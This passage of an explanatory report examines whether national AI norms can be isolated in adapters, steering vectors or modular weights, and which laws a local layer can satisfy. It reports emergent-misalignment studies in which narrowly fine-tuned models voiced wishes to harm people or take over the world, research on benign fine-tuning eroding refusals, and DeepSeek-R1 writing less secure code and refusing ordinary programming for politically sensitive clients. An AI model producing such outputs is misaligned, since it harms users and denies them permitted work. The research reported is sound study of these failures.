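The researchers trained Zephyr, a small open model, on 45,746 pairs of answers. Each pair contained a better and a worse answer to the same question, and training made the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In 26,382 pairs, the worse answer drew on the right rule but was the wrong type of response, such as one that failed to warn the user. In the rest, the worse answer was the right type but cited a false rule, such as that green hats offend the elderly. They excluded training questions about any rule that appeared in the test.

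| Model | Right type of response | Share of expected rules it mentioned | Share of mentioned rules that were expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr before this training | 27.8% | 16.7% | 8.8% |
| Zephyr after this training | 47.3% | 52.1% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 28.5% | 38.0% | 16.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo with the correct rules in its prompt | 33.2% | 50.7% | 34.7% |

GPT-4-turbo did hardly better than chance at choosing how to respond, since random guessing among four types would be right about a quarter of the time. The small trained model was much better. Yin and colleagues write that it beat GPT-4-turbo on every measure, but in their figures GPT-4-turbo was slightly more precise about which rules it mentioned. GPT-4-turbo also wrote the rules and the questions and classified the responses, so the test is less independent than it looks. However, people from nine countries also preferred the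 trained model's answers to those of GPT-4o. After training, the model's score on a standard test of general knowledge fell only from 56.8% to 56.6%.

The bottom row of the table suggests that relying on written rules alone is risky, since GPT-4-turbo was given the correct rule and still responded wrongly two times out of three. Training may be a better way to teach a model when to raise a rule, while a written layer supplies the rule itself.

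Newer models still have trouble noticing that a local norm is relevant. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten leading models of early 2026 on norms in ten countries. The models recognised a cultural sensitivity 83.2% of the time when asked about it directly, but 49.9% of the time when it was part of an ordinary task, and every model did worse on the second test. A country adapter would not necessarily solve this. Someone in Oslo who wants to send a hat to Beijing would have the Norwegian adapter attached, but the relevant custom is Chinese. A single model that has learned many countries' norms is better placed to help.

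Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoA*, trained models to favour local answers only when the text refers to a culture. A model completing "A representative Korean dessert drink" should rank sikhye, a sweet rice drink, above espresso. After "Alone at home, drinking", which mentions no culture, it should score the two about equally. Each training step uses the same two drinks in both sentences and rewards the model for both results, so it cannot succeed by favouring Korean drinks everywhere.

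The researchers tested four models in ten language settings. When the text contained a cultural cue, training reduced the share of comparisons in which the models ranked the foreign item above the local one from 43% to 24%. Without a cue, the share was 50.2%, almost even. By contrast, BiasEdit, a method designed to reduce social stereotypes, made Llama favour Korean items almost as strongly without a Korean cue as with one.

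Lee and colleagues store what the model learns in a LoRA adapter, so the two designs are compatible. In principle, one adapter could hold norms for many places and still be removable as a whole. Opposed values may be harder to combine this way than tastes in food, since preferring sikhye in Korea does not contradict preferring espresso in Italy.

A company cannot remove just one country's norms from a joint model. If Thailand repealed a law, the company would have to retrain weights that every country uses, then check that the model's answers for other countries had stayed the same.

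### Steering a model towards a country

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour by adjusting its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, without altering its weights or prompt. Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon University, do this in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*. They collected 4,334 statements about the cultures of 22 countries and used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break the activations for each statement into features that people can often interpret. One feature responds to tea, and another, common to Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey, responds to olives and olive oil.

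They kept the features that gave the most information about a statement's country, then averaged them to make a profile of each country. To steer a model towards Japan, they subtract the average profile of the other 21 countries from Japan's and convert the difference into a list of numbers v. While the model writes, they add v to its activations h:

h′ = h + αv

The operator sets the strength, α. At zero the model behaves normally, and if α is too high the writing deteriorates.

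When creative writing tasks named no country, the answers of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, were closest to the American profile 33.1% of the time and to the British one 26.9%. Two AI judges then compared steered text with text from a prompt that gave the user's country. They considered the steered text truer to the culture in 48% of comparisons and the prompted text in 24%, and the rest were ties. Combining both methods beat the prompt alone in 55% of comparisons.

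Results varied a lot by country. Steering won 19 of 25 comparisons for Thailand but only five for Egypt, where the prompt won 11. Steering also helped for Egypt when the prompt named the country. The researchers set α for each country to the lowest strength at which steered text outscored the prompted text, which probably biases the overall comparison somewhat toward steering.

A steering vector resembles a resource file more closely than an adapter does. Each country has its own list of numbers, people can examine some of the features behind it, and switching it off leaves the weights unchanged. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) describes such vectors, made from prompts like "I live in Turkey", and reports that a vector made for one task also worked on others.

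A single direction may still be too crude for a country's values. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) tried one fixed direction per country on a task involving six moral attributes. It suggests that the fixed direction suited this task poorly, although a more careful search might have found a better direction. Khanuja and colleagues also warn that steering may unintentionally change other behaviour, because a feature can have several meanings. Their judges assessed how well writing reflected a culture, not whether it complied with a law such as Norway's ban on alcohol advertising.

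### Disagreement within a country

Before training an adapter or building a steering vector, someone has to decide what counts as a Thai or an Egyptian answer. Critics object that this reduces a country to a stereotype. Khanuja and colleagues accept that country labels hide differences within a country and that steering too strongly could produce caricatures.

*Whose Norms?* (2026) provides some evidence for the objection. People agreed least when they judged situations set in their own country, perhaps because they knew more of the exceptions. Models sometimes matched the majority answer without reproducing how divided people were. A model using an adapter trained on majority answers might therefore present the majority view in Egypt to a young Egyptian as if nobody there disputed it.

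Yet the same research found that country explained more of the variation in judgements than age or gender did. Leaving country out would not make a model neutral either, as Gemma's bias towards American and British settings shows. Defenders can fairly argue that a rough Egyptian profile may serve an Egyptian user better than an American one that nobody chose.

A more detailed profile might help. CuMA uses age, religion, education and other characteristics as well as country. Sun and colleagues measured how closely its predicted spread of answers matched the real one, with zero meaning a perfect match. CuMA scored 0.187 and full fine-tuning 0.221, so CuMA reproduced disagreement somewhat better. But it needs personal information that users may not want to give, and guessing people's opinions from their religion can stereotype them as much as guessing from their nationality.

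Others would let users choose a perspective instead of assigning one. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier system, OpinionGPT, in which the user selects from 11 adapters for different political, geographic, gender and age groups. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) derives its steering directions from opposite responses to the same dilemma, without mentioning any country. With either method, an Egyptian who disagrees with most other Egyptians would not have to accept the majority's values as a default.

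The objection is much weaker for laws. A Norwegian who thinks the advertising ban is silly must still obey it, so a country label is fully justified there. But a legal rule has exact wording and can change overnight, so a written layer suits it better than an adapter. Adapters are more useful for customs and values, which are hard to write down in full, but people in the same country disagree about these norms most often.

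## Why changes to weights spread, and whether training can keep them apart

State Street's engineers could find each hard-coded phrase with a search and move it without disturbing the millions of lines around it. For the clean-replacement premise to hold, a company must be able to do the same with one country's norms. Written rules and filters can come close because they stay outside the weights. Norms trained into weights are harder to isolate, even in an adapter.

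### Why a learned norm has no address

Ordinary training adjusts every weight that contributed to an error and does nothing to keep behaviours apart. Many behaviours therefore share weights, and each behaviour depends on a large number of them.

A toy network with three weights shows what follows. It answers two kinds of question about beer. The first weight, w, sets how strongly the network reacts to the word "beer". The other two, a and b, turn that reaction into a score r for recommending a brand and a score s for explaining the history of brewing:

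r = a × w

s = b × w

All three weights start at 1, so both scores are 1. A company now wants the network to stop recommending brands, and trains it on recommendations alone, with 0 as the correct score. If the error is r²/2, its slope is r × a for the weight w and r × w for the weight a, and both slopes equal 1. With a step size of 0.5, one round of training lowers w and a to 0.5 each, which gives:

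r = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

s = 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

The network's score for recommending a brand is now much lower, but its score for brewing history has halved, even though no training example was about history. If an engineer restores the history score by setting w back to 1, the recommendation score rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

Changing only a would have avoided the problem. The history score would have stayed at 1, though the recommendation score would have taken two rounds to reach 0.25 instead of one. This is easy to do here because a clearly affects only recommendations, but nobody has a map of what each weight affects in a large model. The company could also have added questions about brewing history to the training examples, but only if someone had foreseen that history was at risk.

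Researchers have tried to find the parts of finished models associated with particular cultures. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) searches four models for neurons (small units that each compute one number) that respond to text about a particular culture and not just to its language. The method labels the most selective 1% of neurons as culture-specific. Because that share is fixed in advance, the method will find candidates in any model, and finding them doesn't show that they contain everything the model has learned about a culture. The effect of removing such parts may also be temporary. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which models quickly relearned a concept after researchers had cut out the parts associated with it.

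### Insecure code and violent answers

Narrow training can have strange effects on unrelated behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. The model then sometimes gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, including that it wanted to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the size of the effect depended on the questions. About 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that the original team had selected after seeing results, but only 6% on 48 questions chosen beforehand. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then extended the experiment to 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights.

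The researchers trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code as a control, since any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety a little. Both copies then completed 240 unfinished sentences, three times each. When completing a sentence about what the speaker would do after a betrayal of trust, the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun. Another AI model scored each completion from 0 to 10 for how well aligned it was. The table gives the gap between the two copies' scores in two separate runs, for every model with a statistically significant effect in at least one run.

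| Model | Weights | Gap, first run | Gap, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The other seven models showed no significant effect, so emergent misalignment is far from inevitable. But the two models that showed it both times have more than 200 billion weights, and a company that wanted one capable base model for every country would probably choose a large model. Schreiber and Goldstein used LoRA adapters with the same settings as the original study. Detaching an adapter would restore the model's old behaviour, but while the adapter was attached, training on code changed what the model wrote about betrayal.

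Their most encouraging result is that stopping training early could prevent the misalignment while keeping most of what the model had learned. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task by the eighth of 40 training steps, before the misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs with a significant effect, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. In the other two, it would have kept 75% and 87%. For GPT-4o, whose intermediate versions the researchers couldn't save, a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

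Early stopping may work less well for norms. When the researchers trained models on medical material, early stopping prevented the spread to untruthful answers in 67% of cases. They found side effects harder to separate when the training subject was closer to them in meaning, and a rule about what a model may say on politics is closer in meaning to honesty than code is.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, offer some evidence of how the effect spreads. They compared a model's internal activations before and after narrow fine-tuning and found that the changes for the training prompts overlapped with the changes for unrelated test questions, as would be expected if both kinds of prompt relied on shared weights. They also tried different learning schedules for one task and found no strong run that stayed better aligned while fitting the training data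 equally well. Early stopping is compatible with that result, because a run that stops early fits the data slightly less well.

Fine-tuning on subjects other than code can also make misalignment spread. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines three models built to study this effect, each fine-tuned on a single subject. On questions outside that subject, the medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

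### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Training on harmless material can also have side effects, mostly on how often a model refuses dangerous requests. Adding Norwegian norms could therefore carry some risk, even though a defender of adapters could reasonably point out that lessons in etiquette are much less dubious than insecure code.

The standard example of a change that spreads is training on school mathematics exercises, which can make a model less safe. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews earlier work in which this happened to Llama 2, and in which harmless examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematical formats reduced safety the most. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B became substantially less safe after ordinary LoRA training on the same exercises, although training on harmful material had a larger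 effect. A method designed to protect the internal structure behind refusals preserved much more of the models' safety, and the models still learned the mathematics.

The size of the loss varies widely. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51%. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning models that process speech on harmless recordings raised the success rate of harmful requests from below 10% to as much as 87.12%. The researchers selected these recordings with a measure of proximity, so a random selection would probably do less damage.

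According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), harmless training disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that steers harmful requests towards a refusal. The paper argues that this also explains why developers can restore a model's safety fairly easily. If so, the model can still identify harmful requests, but identifying them no longer leads to a refusal.

A company could miss the damage if it tested only what it had meant to change. Yin and colleagues, for example, checked their model's general knowledge after teaching it local customs, but such a test doesn't show whether the model still refuses to help with a weapon. After training an adapter on Norwegian table manners, the company would have to check the model's refusals again, and repeat the check after every later correction to that adapter.

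### Political words and insecure code

The experiments so far started with code or arithmetic and found changes in the model's values. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a study by the security company CrowdStrike, suggests that a country's political norms might also affect a model's code. The researchers gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with published weights. The system prompt said that the model was writing code, and some versions added that the code was for a particular client, such as a financial institution based in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs. The details about the client were irrelevant to the tasks.

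The researchers ran every task five times with each of 121 versions of the prompt, producing 30,250 responses. When the prompt had no added details, 19% of the programs had serious security flaws. When the client was an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about eight percentage points.

DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied. Sometimes it planned the program in detail in its visible reasoning and then replied only that it could not help. The researchers ran the published weights without the filters in DeepSeek's app, so the refusals must come from the weights.

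The evidence about flawed code is weaker than the evidence about refusals. Each version of the prompt produced 250 programs, so the Tibetan figure means 68 were flawed, compared with about 48 at the normal rate. Among 121 versions, one or two might differ that much by chance. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, but does not say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons. An AI judge identified the flawed programs, and its ratings matched a human expert's for 91% of a sample of 85.

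In a separate test, the researchers asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community. Every version had severe flaws, and the administrators' page was open to anyone. A website for a football fan club had milder flaws. But the Uyghur request contained many sensitive terms, so this comparison cannot show which of them mattered.

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to identify a cause. It thinks DeepSeek probably did not teach the model to write bad code for particular groups. It suggests that training to satisfy Chinese rules on AI, which require services to "adhere to core socialist values", gave these names negative associations that affected unrelated work. That would be a form of emergent misalignment. The cause may also have nothing to do with political training. The training data may have contained less competent code connected with these places, or an unusual client may distract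 the model. Deciding between these explanations would require training the same model with and without the political material, as Waight and colleagues did with Llama and state media.

DeepSeek also trained a version of Meta's Llama on answers from the full DeepSeek-R1. This smaller model showed the same pattern, often more strongly. If the pattern does come from Chinese speech rules, the training transferred those rules to an American company's model along with reasoning and programming skills. Rules kept in a separate Chinese filter would not have been transferred.

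### Separate modules for each language

The methods described so far add a norm to a model that was not designed to keep norms apart, which is like editing a program whose text is mixed into its code. Some researchers have tried the equivalent of internationalising a program from the start, by reserving certain weights for certain material during training.

Models trained on many languages tend to get worse at each one as the number grows, because the languages share a limited number of weights. In an early example of separating them, Pfeiffer, Goyal and colleagues (2022) built X-MOD, a model in which every language has its own small module in each layer (*Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality by Pre-training Modular Transformers*). A Swahili sentence passes through the shared weights and the Swahili modules, so training on it leaves the Finnish modules unchanged. The shared part has 270 million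 weights, and each language adds 7 million.

X-MOD was tested against an otherwise identical model in which all languages shared a single module. With 60 languages, X-MOD scored 62.8 on average at recognising names in text, against 58.8 for the shared model. For Swahili, the scores on this task were 73.4 and 57.2. At judging whether one sentence follows from another, the averages were closer, at 73.5 and 72.5. Separation therefore improved quality here, but with 13 languages and a short training run, the shared model was slightly better.

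The main drawback is storage. Modules for 60 languages contain 420 million weights, more than the shared part. They don't slow the model down, because each sentence uses only one language's modules.

The X-MOD results also suggest that separation should come early. When Pfeiffer and colleagues attached language adapters to a model that had already learned all its languages in shared weights, the adapters performed about as well or as badly as the underlying model and could not undo the earlier interference. But the researchers could add a new language to X-MOD later by training only that language's modules and vocabulary. The new language then worked as well as if it had been included from the start, and the existing languages were unaffected.

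This is the closest that learned weights have come to supporting a new language by adding a file. But X-MOD is less separate than a set of resource files, because the researchers also trained the shared weights on every language. They tested the model only with its modules, so their results don't show how much Swahili it would retain without them. X-MOD also only filled in missing words and classified text, so its output contained no manners or political opinions to separate.

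### Confining knowledge to chosen weights

Gradient routing goes further by controlling which weights each piece of training text may change. At every step, training calculates a gradient for each weight, which tells it how far and in which direction to move that weight. Gradient routing multiplies some gradients by a mask:

new weight = old weight − step size × mask × gradient

A mask of 1 allows the usual change and a mask of 0 prevents it. In the toy network, a mask of 0 on w would have protected the brewing history. The original version from 2024 applies its masks slightly earlier, to the signals passed back through the network during training. After training, a developer can delete the chosen weights and, ideally, with them everything the model learned from the chosen text.

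Cloud and colleagues first tried this with handwritten digits. They trained a network to compress images into 32 numbers, using 16 of them for the digits 0 to 4 and the other 16 for 5 to 9. A second network given only one half could redraw that half's digits but had almost no information about the rest.

Language was harder to divide. In a model with 700 million weights, researchers confined 20 words connected with virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to certain weights and then deleted those weights. The deletion raised the model's prediction error by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After a short repair on ordinary text and a brief attempt to teach the virology back, the error was still 0.182 higher on virology texts and 0.032 higher on ordinary text. The method had removed some knowledge of virology, but much of it remained, and the model had become slightly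 worse at predicting ordinary text.

Cloud and colleagues confined what a model learned from the word "California" to one position in its internal representation. Oregon, Texas and Sacramento then became associated with the same position, although nobody had routed those words there. They call this absorption. It helps a developer who cannot label every relevant document, because what the model learns from unlabelled ones tends to end up in the right place. But a module meant for Thailand's lèse-majesté law might also absorb what the model knows about other monarchies, and deleting it would then affect answers about Denmark.

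Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method by blocking changes to the protected weights. They trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish confined to its own weights. Even when a fifth of the Spanish text had no label, very little leaked into the rest of the model. After the researchers deleted the Spanish weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 0.7% of the unlabelled text.

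Shilov and colleagues then separated biology from the rest of English Wikipedia in a model with 254 million weights. This took about 5% or 6% more computing to reach the same quality on other subjects. To test whether the biology was really gone, they tried to teach it again. The model needed 350 training steps to recover, the same as a model that had never been trained on articles about biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model that had learned biology and then had it suppressed recovered in 50 steps. The researchers describe their work as a proof of concept because the models were tiny by current standards.

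The largest test so far is a method called GRAM. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a model one large core and four small modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. If E₁ is the core and E₂ to E₅ are the modules, the output of each such layer for an input h is:

output = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + m₄E₄(h) + m₅E₅(h)

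The operator switches each module on by setting its m to 1, or off by setting it to 0, so one trained model can serve a virologist and a member of the public differently. Training it takes about as much compute as training one ordinary model. Filtering the data instead would take five training runs, one for the core alone and one for each subject.

Roland and colleagues measure quality as the share of an ordinary model's training needed to get the same result. In a test with children's stories, the core scored 0.94 and the topics that were switched on scored 0.95, close to the results of separately filtered models. A topic that was switched off still scored 0.61, partly because separation can remove only what is specific to that topic, and predicting any story depends mostly on knowing English.

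The method still closely matched filtering when the researchers scaled it up to models with 5 billion weights. When half the training text had no labels, it did better than filtering, scoring 0.60 on removed subjects against filtering's 0.85 (lower is better). Several modules worked well together, whereas adapters for different subjects interfered with one another when the researchers switched them all on. A layered system would need modules that work together if one request involved two countries' rules.

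Adapters did about as well as GRAM in the simpler tests, as long as the base model had never seen the restricted subjects. That condition would be very hard to meet for local norms. Waight and colleagues found copies of state media scattered across the web, so a developer who sorted text by source would leave most of them in the core. Absorption might catch some of these copies, but nobody has tested it on this kind of political material.

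Two further limits matter for norms. Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible when two abilities overlap heavily. Bladon and Bent found that models often acquire a national slant during post-training, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would survive that stage.

These methods require a developer to plan ahead, and most existing models were not built with them. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move dangerous knowledge within a model that already has it. Further training writes the knowledge into removable parts while adjusting the original parts to work without it, and the original parts gradually lose it.

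### Parts trained on separate data

FlexOlmo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), separates whole datasets. It was meant for organisations such as hospitals and publishers that want to contribute to a model without handing over their documents. Each organisation gets a copy of a public model, adds a new part called an expert, and trains the expert on its own data while the public weights stay frozen. The developers then combine the experts into one model, in which a router chooses several of them for each word or fragment of a word.

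No expert learns from another organisation's documents, so removing an expert removes all the direct influence of its organisation's data. This is a stronger guarantee than gradient routing can give. When the researchers removed the expert trained on news from a version with eight experts, the model became worse at writing news articles, but its results on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

In a comparison of quality, a version with four experts averaged 47.8 across 24 tests. A model trained on all the data together scored 51.5 but needed twice as much computing. With equal computing and half the data, the joint model scored 46.3. Separation therefore lowered the score by about four points compared with the best result, but did not lower it for a developer with a fixed amount of computing. However, the finished eight-expert model has 37 billion weights and uses 20 billion at a time, while the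 public model has 7 billion.

A model can still learn a norm when a dataset that contains it is left out, because other data may contain the same norm. If a publisher withdraws its newspapers, the model may still have been trained on Reddit posts that discuss the same articles. Similarly, someone who built a Thai expert from Thai legal and news texts could remove those texts completely and still find that the public model tends to avoid criticising the king. The Oversight Board's results suggest that some models already do this.

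### A removable set of refusals

Languages, subjects and datasets are easier to mark out than norms. The closest published case to a separated norm may be the safety expert in *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026). The paper extended FlexOlmo's approach to post-training, with separate experts for mathematics, programming, software tool use and safety. The safety expert learned to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The table gives the combined model's scores as the researchers added each expert.

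| Experts in the model | Safety | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 51.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 48.9 |
| Mathematics | 69.5 | 57.9 | 20.2 | 43.4 |
| And programming | 72.4 | 58.5 | 48.1 | 38.5 |
| And tool use | 74.9 | 56.5 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| And safety | 94.0 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 38.7 |

The last two rows come close to clean replacement. Adding the safety expert raised the safety score by 19 points and changed the other scores by less than two points. In the earlier rows, however, the mathematics expert alone raised the safety score by 18 points, perhaps because the researchers had mixed general conversations into every expert's training. Much of the model's safe behaviour was therefore outside the safety expert, and an operator who removed that expert would not remove all of that behaviour.

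The full model averaged 49.1 across seven kinds of task, against 50.5 for a model retrained on everything together. It also scored ten points lower in conversation than the original.

When Morrison and colleagues froze the shared weights, as FlexOlmo does, the experts performed much worse, perhaps because learning a new behaviour changes more of the model than learning new facts. They had to let training change some shared weights and then average the results across experts. They still describe the experts as replaceable, but this step weakens the separation. Norms may also be hard to keep separate, because they too are a matter of behaviour.

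Training has separated preferences more cleanly when the habits were far simpler than knowing when to praise a host's cooking. Cloud and colleagues trained a simulated agent to walk to a diamond or a ghost on a grid of 25 squares, and used gradient routing to put each habit in its own module. They could then steer the agent to diamonds by using the diamond module alone, even though they had labelled only a small part of its training.

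Neither experiment involved norms that differ between countries. To separate such norms, a developer would have to label the training text by the norms it reflects, which is much harder than telling Spanish from English or virology from Lisp. Thai newspapers, for example, seldom state that nobody may criticise the king. The norm appears mainly in what they leave out, so there is no passage to label.

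## Laws that a local layer can satisfy and laws that it cannot

Laws are written down, so they are much easier to identify than a habit of Thai newspapers, but a policy layer can satisfy only some of them. Legislators choose which part of a system to regulate, and it may not be one that engineers can replace. Some laws concern what a system shows to users in one country, while others concern the text a developer trained on, what the finished weights contain, or how the company runs itself. The coverage premise holds only for laws that a company can satisfy by changing what users in that country receive.

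| Law | What it requires | Is a change to outputs in one country enough? |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on "nudification" systems | No system on the market that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | Usually, if the safeguards work reliably |
| EU duty to mark AI output | A machine-readable mark on generated text, images, audio and video | Mostly, though files travel |
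| EU duty to have a copyright policy | Respect for publishers' refusals to let others mine their work | No, it concerns how developers gather training text |
| EU duty to summarise training data | A public description of what the model learned from | No, but publishing a document is enough |
| China's generative AI measures | Lawful answers, and training data that is lawful and of good quality | Only for the rules on answers |
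| China's standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Checks on sources of training data, and test questions for the model | Only for the test questions |
| EU data protection law | A legal basis for using personal data, including any the weights retain | Not always |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework and incident reports | No, the company itself has to act |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, from January 2027 | No, the company itself has to act |

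### What the nudification ban applies to

A nudification app turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a realistic nude image. An EU ban on such systems took effect on 2 December 2026. It also covers general image generators and chatbots that people can use for the same purpose (Koever, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*).

This looks like a rule about outputs, since the harm comes from the picture. The official text is broader. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits placing such a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. A company that provides a system breaks the ban in either of two situations:

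- Making these images is the system's intended purpose.
- The system's design, training or features make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result, and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against them.

Someone who merely uses a system breaks the ban only by using it for the purpose of making such material.

The ban therefore applies to the whole product, including its safeguards. According to the regulation's preamble, companies may still develop the technical ability to generate images of all kinds. The safeguards it lists include cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, but also safe prompts, filters and limits on use. So a company could leave its weights unchanged and run a guard model for users in the EU.

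The guard would still have to match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to get around it in foreseeable ways. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report. OpenAI and Google already block requests for nude images of real people, but Koever notes that users can bypass these blocks. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

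A filter that looks only at the picture also cannot tell whether the person shown has explicitly consented, which determines whether a nude image is lawful. A general chatbot can refuse every such request, but a system built to make intimate images needs a reliable way to collect and prove consent. A file of local rules could not supply this, because it is a function, like the billing system in the Danish hospitals.

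A separate layer is less useful when the weights are published, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter its developer recommends. Under the European Union's text, a provider has to consider how people might get around the safeguards without significant technical modification. A detachable filter may do little to meet that requirement, whereas removing refusals from the weights normally takes at least some further training. Developers of open models therefore have a reason to put this norm in the weights, even though doing so goes against the software rule. Anyone who deliberately removes the safeguards from an open model becomes liable for the altered version, which limits the original developer's exposure.

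A law's geographical limits also don't always match national borders. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the AI Act, shows that the Act covers providers outside the EU when people use their system's output in the EU. If a provider filtered only European users' requests, someone in Ohio could still make a fake nude of a woman in Lyon and send it to her colleagues. It is unclear whether the provider would then have broken the ban, because its duty depends on placing the system on the EU market or putting it into service there.

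A country layer makes little sense for child sexual abuse material, because most countries treat it as a serious crime and a company has no good reason to let its product generate it anywhere. This part of the ban belongs in the common model and its common filters.

### Marks on generated content

A second EU duty became fully applicable on the same day. It requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. The duty began in August 2026, but systems already on the market had four more months to comply. Jarovsky lists exceptions, including one for tools that only help with standard editing.

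A local layer works well for marking, because a company can add a mark to an image after the model has made it, without changing the weights. The company could turn marking on only in Europe, but an image made in Ohio may end up in Lyon, and a missing mark is hard to add once the file has left the company's servers. A hidden mark takes little away from users elsewhere, so marking every image is probably simpler than working out where each file will go.

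### Copyright in the training text

EU law generally allows people to copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, which means analysing them by computer, but rightsholders can opt out. *Article 53* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including identifying and respecting these opt-outs. Developers who publish their weights under an open licence are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but they still need this policy.

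No filter can satisfy such a rule. By the time a model answers its first question, its developer has already copied the articles.

Suppose an American company trains a model in Texas on articles whose French publisher has opted out, then offers the model in France. *Recital 106*, a paragraph of the Act's preamble published by the European Commission, states that the duty applies wherever the training took place. Otherwise, a company could gain an advantage in Europe by training where copyright protection is weaker. This treats a model like a toaster, which must meet European rules to be sold in Europe wherever it was made.

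Copyright law, by contrast, primarily regulates an act under the law of the place where it occurs (Quintais, 2025, *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*). In an earlier Wolters Kluwer blog post, *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, Quintais argues that a preamble explains a law's purpose but cannot create duties of its own. On that argument, Recital 106 cannot extend copyright law to Texas. The post's second argument is that offering a finished model involves no further mining. The company does its mining in Texas, before it offers anything in France, so offering the model there doesn't infringe the French publisher's rights under the mining rules.

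Defenders of a wider reach reply that the copying in Texas was an essential step towards a product for France, so the whole process is connected to Europe. Quintais answers that copyright law and the AI Act both treat training a model and selling it as separate acts.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because Quintais accepts that European law applies if part of the mining has a clear connection with EU territory, and collecting web pages may have one. The hardest case is a dataset that another organisation gathered, such as the web archive Common Crawl. That organisation may have no duties under the AI Act, and the model's developer may be unable to tell whether the organisation respected every opt-out.

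Quintais's objection is persuasive about copyright infringement, but it offers little reassurance to a company planning a common model, because the company can be fined for breaching the AI Act even if nobody has infringed a copyright.

A pending case brought by the Hungarian publisher Like Company against Google over its Gemini chatbot may not settle the matter. TechnoLlama's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright* reports that Google argued at the hearing that Hungarian law could not apply to training done elsewhere. Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the EU's highest court, recommended in November 2026 that the judges decline to answer the questions about training. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), his reasons were that there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, and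 that training is not an "online use" of them. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he discusses training outside the EU anyway, but warns that some of his views on such hypothetical matters are provisional.

He thinks retrieval is different, because a chatbot that fetches news articles to answer a question is making an online use of them, which can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances. A company that moved Hungarian news out of its training data and into a store of retrieved documents would therefore exchange one copyright problem for another. A store of statutes would not raise this problem, since the right protects press publications.

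### A public summary of the training data

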